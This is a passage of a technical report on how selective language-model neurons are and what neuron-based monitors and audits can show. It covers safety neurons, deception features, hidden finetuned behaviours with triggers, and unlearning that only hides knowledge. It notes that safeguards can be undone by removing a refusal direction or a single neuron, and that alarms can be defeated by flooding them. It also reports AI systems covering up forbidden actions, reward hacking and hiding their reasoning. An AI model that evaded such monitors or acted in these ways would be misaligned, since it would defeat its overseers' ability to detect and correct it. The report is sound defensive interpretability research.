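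In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives a theoretical reason why neurons might be more selective than directions. Superposition is more necessary in the residual stream, which has to fit many concepts into few dimensions, and adding superposition in the neurons would create too much interference. If this is right, two directions can overlap in the residual stream without being produced by the same neurons.

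### Sparsity in larger models

Goodfire's 2.9% result came from one model. In a similar test, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still rose, because the larger models have so many more.

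| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models appear sparser when measured by the share of neurons that carry a behaviour, but less sparse when measured by the number. The number matters more to a researcher who has to examine each neuron.

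These numbers probably overestimate how many neurons the models need, because inneratom-ai, like Goodfire, kept the most active neurons, which aren't always the ones that affect the output most. Part of the increase may come from the limit on loss. Larger models have lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount, 0.058 for a loss of 2 compared with 0.087 for a loss of 3. The count also covers everything a model does at a token, so a larger model may use more neurons because it does more things at once, without using more for any one of them.

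Goodfire's figure of 7.8% excludes one expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched because it is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

Mixture-of-experts models may be a favourable case. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used k-sparse probing on twelve models and found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, especially when the router used few experts at a time. However, an expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the narrow range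 of inputs. inneratom-ai did not repeat this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that selectivity grows with size in only one population of neurons. They ran the same text through pairs of separately trained models and looked for *Rosetta neurons*, pairs of neurons that are each other's best match in the other model. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons followed

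number of Rosetta neurons ∝ (total neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share falls to 40% of what it was.

Rosetta neurons became more selective as models grew, while other neurons stayed unselective on average. One Rosetta neuron picked out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron that responded to JavaScript scored 0.09 because it also responded to related languages and general web code.

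These results do not necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because the two studies measured different things. Dravid and colleagues scored a language-model neuron as selective if its output vector strongly affected a few tokens and barely affected the rest. A neuron that promoted refusal in many different wordings could serve a single function and still score low. They acknowledge that their measures are proxies that can compare populations of neurons but cannot determine how many concepts a given neuron represents.

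They explain the trend by the model's limited capacity. The concepts that help most with prediction get their own neurons, and the rest share neurons. If the usefulness of the r-th most important concept falls as 1/r^β, the number of concepts with their own neuron grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. A β of 1.67 gives the exponent of 0.6 above. If this explanation is right, a model is more likely to have dedicated neurons for common concepts than for a rare kind of deception.

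### Counts of safety neurons

These results come from general text and simple tasks, so they don't show how many components carry refusal or deception. For that reason, testingthewaters asked for tests on jailbreaks. Some researchers have counted safety neurons directly, but their counts differ widely.

Chen and colleagues copied the activations of their highest-ranked neurons from a safety-trained model into a version without that training. Copying about 20,000 neurons brought that version to more than 90% of the safety-trained model's score. Copying 20,000 random neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, had no effect. When the team repeated the training with five random seeds, more than 95% of the highest-ranked neurons were the same.

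The figure of 20,000 depends partly on the 90% target, because safety improved gradually as the team copied more neurons. The team also counted only MLP neurons. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included attention and found a much smaller share.

| | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they call a neuron | A hidden unit in an MLP | A row or column of any weight matrix, including attention |
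| What makes it a safety neuron | Safety training changed its activation strongly | Removing it noticeably changes a layer's output on every harmful request tested |
| How they tested the set | Adding its safety-trained activity to a less safe model | Removing it from a safe model |
| Size of the set | 2.9% to 5.7% of MLP neurons | Less than 1% of parameters |

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of the units that Zhao and colleagues found were in attention. Chen and colleagues did not look there, and those units are not neurons as this report uses the term.

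The two tests would give different counts even for the same units. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to a refusal projection, and the model refuses when the projection is 8 or more. Removing any 21 of them stops the refusals, but restoring refusal from a projection of zero takes 80. A threshold like this would also explain why Zhao and colleagues saw harmful answers jump once they had removed enough units, while Chen and colleagues, who used a continuous safety score, saw gradual change.

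Zhao and colleagues did not select only units that matter less for harmless requests, so some may be important for processing any text. Removing the set lowered average scores on general knowledge and school mathematics by only 1 to 3 points, which suggests most of the set isn't essential to everything the model does. Tests of harmless refusals, such as declining an impossible request, would show more precisely what the set does.

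They also found that the sets for different languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. Different neurons can add to the same direction, so this is compatible with evidence that well-supported languages share a refusal direction. Noise could also account for some of the difference. A unit has to pass the threshold on every request, so one close to the threshold could pass in English and fail in Italian by chance. Comparing the sets from two halves of the English requests would show how much overlap to expect within one language.

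At the other extreme, *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi) reports that single neurons can control whether a model refuses.

### Neurons shared with helpfulness

Chen and colleagues also trained models for helpfulness and ranked neurons in the same way, and about 15,000 neurons appeared in both the safety and helpfulness sets. Two sets of 20,000 neurons chosen at random from Llama 2 would be expected to share about 1,100. The safety count therefore does not mean that a model has 20,000 neurons devoted to safety.

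The shared neurons affect both behaviours. In Llama 2, copying their activations from the helpful model into the safe one raised the safe model's helpfulness score by 9.3 points and its harmfulness score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction lowered the helpful model's harmfulness score by 12.9 points and its helpfulness score by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same trade-off. The two kinds of training therefore seem to set many of the same neurons to different levels.

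The ranking's probable bias towards very active neurons could explain some of the overlap between the two sets. The rankings for reasoning and for extracting information from text correlated much less with the safety ranking, which is some evidence against this explanation. But those tasks use quite different text, so different neurons may have been active.

The tokens promoted by the top safety neurons' output vectors have no apparent connection to safety either. In Llama 2, they included words for food, conjunctions and closing brackets. Shone and Dunlap, by contrast, found readable neurons behind facts. A neuron can matter for safety even if safety isn't its main function, so a list of safety neurons is a poor guide to which components would have a selective tuning curve. To estimate how many neurons are more specific to safety, the experimenter could copy only the roughly 5,000 that the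 two sets don't share and measure how much safety they restore.

### Regrowth after retraining

For deception, the only comparable experiment is small. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, repeatedly removed SAE features associated with deception from DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, and then retrained it on false statements. Each of the ten cycles removed up to 50 features with the highest score:

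score = highest activation on false statements / average activation on true statements

The score fell sharply after each ablation but returned to its earlier level or higher within five rounds of retraining. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed and entangled with the model's general language ability.

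The recovery is weak evidence for that conclusion, because retraining on 1,000 false statements could teach the model to produce them again even if the ablation had removed every relevant component. Other components may already have carried the behaviour before the ablation (redundancy), or retraining may have created or strengthened them afterwards (regrowth). To look for redundancy, the experimenter has to test the model after the ablation and before any retraining.

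The score is also a poor measure of deception. It divides a maximum by an average, so a single unusual false statement can give a feature a high score. It also measures activations rather than how often the model states falsehoods. Most of the rise in perplexity occurred during retraining, so the narrow training data may have caused the rise. Kapelko acknowledges that the study did not ablate random features as a control.

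A better experiment would compare how quickly three models learn to produce false statements: one with its deception features removed, one with the same number of random features removed, and one that was never trained on false statements. If the first learned no faster than the third, the ablation probably removed most of what the model had learned. If it learned much faster, the ablation left something that helped it relearn. In Shone and Dunlap's second study, most of the methods tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which is a reason to expect that ablation would also leave something behind.

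## What selectivity measurements let an auditor conclude

Ablating a component can leave a behaviour intact, so finding one component for deception does not show that it is the only one. An auditor may want to make four claims, one of which is "The model has no other component for X", where X is a behaviour or concept. The table shows how much support each claim can get.

| Claim | Best supporting measurement | How strong the support can be | What would refute the claim |
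|---|---|---|---|
| This component detects X | A tuning curve on new topics and sources, with near misses | Strong | Near misses activate the component as much as X does |
| It detects every form of X | Its sensitivity to each form separately | Good for the forms tested, weak for the rest | One form that reliably fails to activate it |
| It responds to nothing else | Its response rate on a large sample of realistic text without X | Good for a stated rate on similar text, weak for "nothing" | One unrelated kind of input that reliably activates it |
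| The model has no other component for X | Repeated ablation, followed by a new search for X | Weak | A probe still finds X, or the behaviour continues, without the component |

The evidence an auditor needs depends on how they want to use the component. If they only look more closely when it activates, it is enough that the component detects X. If they treat the model as safe when the component is inactive, it must detect every form of X. If they act on its activation without further checks, it must respond to almost nothing else. Ablating the component to fix the model works only if no other component can take over its function.

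### Detecting X in every form

A few hundred prompts can be enough to show that a component detects X. If its response rises with X on new topics and stays low for near misses, the main remaining doubt is about confounds nobody thought to test.

Saying that a component detects a concept is a weaker claim than saying that it represents the concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts Freiesleben's definition, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the output. A tuning curve tests only the first of these conditions, which is enough for using the component as an alarm.

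Showing that a component detects every form of X is much harder. Suppose an auditor tests requests for help with violence in 20 forms, such as different languages, slang and code comments, with 50 prompts for each. If the component responds to all 1,000 prompts, there is a 95% probability that its sensitivity to any one of these forms is above 94%. But even if the 20 forms were a random sample of all possible forms, the component could still miss up to 13% of forms at the same confidence level. Adding prompts in the same 20 forms would not lower that limit.

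Real test sets are worse than a random sample, because auditors test the forms they can think of and attackers look for the others. A single failure refutes the claim that a component detects its target in every form. Weng and colleagues' exploitation feature failed to activate on a request in Hindi, and deception features stayed inactive during most lies in the Secret Agenda game. A narrower claim, such as "detects requests of this kind in English", may still hold.

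### Responding to nothing else

If a component doesn't respond to a large sample of unrelated prompts, an auditor can set an upper limit on how often it responds to similar text, but no sample can show that it never responds to unrelated text. The auditor should therefore state a rate, a threshold and a kind of text, as in "fewer than 1 in 1,000 customer-service conversations push this component above 5".

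The choice of text matters as much as the number of prompts. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report, for example, comes from a comparison with random text. They also acknowledge that some neurons have several roles, and describe a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "tornado" mode. If 1% of a neuron's strong responses come from an unrelated concept, a random sample of 15 strong responses will miss that concept 86% of the time.

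A component's rare second role may do little harm in ordinary monitoring. It matters more if someone wants to defeat an alarm based on that component, because they can send large amounts of harmless text that sets it off until reviewers stop checking.

### Having no other component

The claim that no other component exists depends on a search that found nothing. One round of ablation is not enough, since a backup may become active only after the ablation. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) searched for neurons that affected refusal in models that process images as well as text, ablated them and then searched again. The second search found backup neurons that the first had missed.

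An auditor can also remove the component's contribution and train a new probe on what is left. If the probe still separates X from near misses on held-out data, another component carries information about X, although the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the auditor has ruled out only the kind of signal that the probe could find, in the layers and at the tokens they searched. For example, a linear probe would miss X if the model represented it by activating exactly one of two directions, because neither direction tracks X by itself.

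### One bad case in 10,000

Even a component with good evidence for the first three claims can make a poor alarm when X is rare. Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one response in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million responses:

- 100 are deceptive, and the alarm catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are honest, and the alarm goes off for 9,999 of them.

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 (0.94%) are real and 9,999 are false.

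For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Showing that a component meets this standard requires more than 30,000 honest responses without a false alarm. The component would also have to be much more selective. If its activations on honest and deceptive responses are normally distributed with equal spread, the original alarm requires a d-prime of about 4 and the improved one about 5.4. Wu and colleagues found a d-prime of roughly 2 on held-out data for their chosen concept neurons. At that level, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only 37% of deceptive responses.

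The original alarm is still useful as a first filter. It reduces a million responses to about 10,000, which the auditor can pass to a slower check, such as a second model that reads the whole conversation. If this check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the alarm's, it leaves about 90 real cases and 100 false ones, so 47% of the remaining alarms are real. The second check helps much less if it fails on the same texts as the alarm. If half the false alarms also trigger the second check, for example because both respond to crime fiction, only 1.8% of the remaining alarms are real.

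The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. If errors are independent, a rate of 1% per message becomes about 18% for a conversation of 20 messages. An auditor who plans to review whole conversations should measure the rate on whole conversations.

### Narrow or broad, sparse or distributed

How an auditor should build the alarm depends on whether X is sparse or distributed and how broadly the components are tuned. A narrowly tuned component responds only to X or one form of it, while a broadly tuned one also responds to other things.

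| | Few components carry X | Many components carry X |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tuning | Cheapest to inspect, but one failure can disable the whole check | Each component is easy to understand, but an incomplete list misses some forms of X |
| Broad tuning | Cheap to monitor, but other inputs cause false alarms | A single component gives little information, so the auditor needs a probe |

When only a few components respond to X and each is narrowly tuned, the auditor can plot a full tuning curve for each one and base the alarm directly on their responses. But if one component misses a form of X, there are few others to catch it. Suppose a new form of X, such as another language, has a 10% chance of getting no response from any given component. With one component, 10% of new forms go undetected. With five components that fail independently, and an alarm that goes off when any of them responds,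 1 in 100,000 goes undetected. The false alarm rate also rises, up to about 5% if each component has a rate of 1%. If all five depend on the same earlier signal, however, they fail together, and 10% of new forms again go undetected.

A safety behavior that depends on few components is also easier to sabotage. The single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is convenient to monitor, but anyone who can edit the model's weights can remove it.

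When tuning is narrow, a model might have 200 components that each respond to a different form of dangerous request. An auditor who monitors only one of them misses the other 199 forms. Flagging a request when any of the 200 responds covers every form, but a false-alarm rate of just 0.01% per component can add up to 2%. A trained probe can reduce false alarms by weighting the components, provided its training examples cover all 200 forms. If they cover only 150, training provides no basis for giving weight to the other 50 components. Choosing components by their descriptions can then work better, because it needs no examples.

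An auditor who finds a few broadly tuned components often needs a very small probe that combines their activations. Suppose one component has an activation of 10 on bomb requests and 8 on questions about fireworks, and another has 0 on bomb requests and 8 on fireworks questions. The first component separates the two kinds of prompt poorly if its responses vary much. Subtracting the second component's activation from the first's gives 10 for bomb requests and 0 for fireworks questions, a wider gap than either component gives alone.

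When tuning is broad and many components carry X, a trained probe has its greatest advantage, but it depends on whether the components make the same mistakes. If each of k components has a d-prime of d and their noise has a correlation of ρ, their average has

d-prime = d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

For 64 components, each with a d of 0.5, this is 4 if the noise is independent and only 1.5 if ρ is 0.1. At that correlation, adding more components can't raise it above 1.6. A probe with unequal weights can do better if some components track the shared noise, because it can subtract those components, as in the fireworks example.

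Probes on full activations are hard to beat when labelled examples exist. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reported in 2024 that SAE features had advantages over raw activations for bioweapons classifiers in a few situations, but called raw activations a strong baseline and possibly the better choice when performance matters most. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) used trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and found the probes efficient enough for real-time use at scale.

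Single components are easier to inspect than a probe with thousands of weights, but only if there are few of them. A person spending one minute on each would need about 4,800 hours to look at the 286,000 neurons that inneratom-ai counted per token in the largest Gemma 3 model.

### Anthropic's test of neurons in audits

The best recent evidence that single neurons can help an auditor comes from the second of Shone and Dunlap's two neuron studies, published in November 2026. They chose neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches did, but usually not as well as trained classifiers. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods. A trained classifier is therefore better for detecting a known harm with plenty of examples,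 while neurons are more attractive when nobody has collected examples of the harm.

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons reveal behaviour that a model learned through finetuning (further training). The figures here come from *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The test used 68 finetuned adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. Of these, 58 contained a hidden behaviour, such as belief in a false fact or assumptions about the user's gender, and 10 were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor and investigated each of the 58 three times under each of three conditions.

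| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the largest changes made by finetuning | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

One model discussed Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, yet the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. According to Shone and Dunlap, such results are possible because finetuning seems to reuse neurons that already had a role, so the roles of the neurons that change give clues to the new behaviour.

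The 14-point gain over steering is substantial, but the 174 audits behind it covered only 58 models and are not independent, because repeated audits of one model are likely to agree. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge, with access to the training descriptions, so the auditor and the judge may miss the same things. The method also compares the finetuned model with its base version. An auditor who has only the finished model, or who suspects that the behaviour arose in the original training, cannot rely on this comparison.

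The percentages cover only models that had a hidden behaviour. An auditor also needs to know how often the method flags a clean model, and 10 clean models are too few to measure this well, because even if the method flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 24%. If 1 in 100 models in real use had a hidden behaviour, and the method had a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 24%, about 3% of the models it flagged would have one.

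The same study shows that a low test score may not mean a model lacks the knowledge tested. It covered 23 models that researchers had trained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on ordinary multiple-choice questions. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the training.

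In models trained with two of the methods, removing a single direction raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several others, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons restored some of the suppressed answers. The training had apparently added a sparse mechanism that hid the knowledge, so the safeguard was easy to find and undo.

### Unreliable features and easy texts

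In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's earlier results on SAE features, which came from Claude 3 Sonnet, using openly available SAEs for Llama 3.1. They found features and steered with them, but the effects were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features on similar themes. They conclude that current methods often lack the reliability that safety-critical applications need.

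One explanation for the similar features is that an SAE has a fixed number of features and no rule to keep them distinct. Two features can each have a sensible label without a clear boundary between them. This makes it harder to claim that a component responds only to one concept, or that no other component responds to that concept. An auditor who finds a "deception" feature may have found one of several overlapping features, each of which misses some cases of deception.

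Ronge and colleagues used much smaller SAEs than Anthropic's largest, which had about 34 million features, and had to assume that results from one model carry over to another. Their findings are therefore better evidence about openly available tools than about what is possible inside a large AI company.

The two studies are compatible because they judge components by different standards. Shone and Dunlap's auditor used neurons as leads and could check each one against the model's behaviour, so a wrong lead only wasted some time. If a safety-critical alarm gives a wrong reading, there may be no other safeguard to stop a dangerous output from reaching a user. A component can easily be good enough to supply leads for an audit but not good enough to use in an alarm.

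Both results also depend on what the researchers tested. testingthewaters argues that interpretability is meant to predict behaviour in new situations, so success on familiar text proves little. The post suggests asking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This baseline is hard for many safety components to beat, because a component that detects a harmful request adds little if a person can already see the harm from the prompt. The Israeli food example passes easily because nothing in the prompts revealed the behaviour.

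By the same argument, the audit result may be better than it would be in practice. Of the 68 adapters, 63 came from public sources and Shone and Dunlap trained the other 5. Researchers typically train such models on one narrow behaviour, which may leave clearer traces than a problem that emerges gradually from ordinary training.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its main long-term aim of fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now favours research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This includes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team is also studying how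 models think at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

One of Anthropic's reasons is that outputs and written reasoning are becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" during such incidents, and Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability.

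This puts Anthropic at odds with Ronge and colleagues, who recommend shifting from studying internal representations to predicting and controlling outputs. Their advice works best when a model's outputs reveal its problems. If Lindsey is right that models increasingly do their reasoning without writing it down, auditors will need internal measurements even if these are unreliable, and will have to check them against other evidence.

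The selectivity measurements that matter most depend on whether an auditor is monitoring a deployed model or investigating an incident. A monitor looks for very rare events, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most of its alerts false. An investigation starts from a known incident, so false alarms matter less than whether a component contributed to it, and testing that requires ablation and steering.

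One of Anthropic's newer tools describes activations in words instead of examining single components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write the description and another to reconstruct the activation from it. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the team used these descriptions to find cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this, and confirmed the findings with independent methods.

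That confirmation was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions. The four claims also apply to these descriptions. For example, a description that mentions a test is stronger evidence if the auditor knows how often such descriptions appear on inputs that give no sign of a test.

### What a selectivity report should disclose

1. **Component.** The exact model version, layer, token position and sign, and how the researchers turned values at many tokens into one number.
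2. **Selection.** How many candidates the researchers considered, how they chose among them, and whether they measured the chosen ones on separate prompts from other topics and sources.
3. **Claim.** Which of the four claims the report makes, and what result would have refuted it. Researchers should write this down before they run the test.
4. **Test texts.** The sources, languages and formats, and the kinds of text left out. Besides jailbreaks and system prompts, testingthewaters suggests glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that make models behave strangely.
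5. **Comparison texts.** Separate results for random text, ordinary text on the same topic and near misses.
6. **Tuning curves.** The average and spread at each level for each topic, with the baseline used for any sparseness measure.
7. **Invariance.** The correlation, gain and offset for each language and format, including those in which the component did not respond.
8. **Error rates.** Sensitivity and false-alarm rate at a threshold fixed in advance, with confidence intervals that treat paraphrases of one request as related.
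9. **Base rate.** How common X is likely to be in use, and the share of alarms that would then be real.
10. **Baselines.** The same test for random directions, components for unrelated concepts, a trained probe and a person or model that only reads the text.
11. **Interventions.** The effects of ablation and steering on X and on unrelated behaviour, at every strength tested.
12. **Other components.** Where the researchers looked for backups, with what method, and how many rounds of ablation they ran.
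13. **Failures.** Examples of missed cases and false alarms, and the number of tested components that showed nothing.
14. **Expiry.** Which changes to the model, such as further finetuning, would require new measurements.
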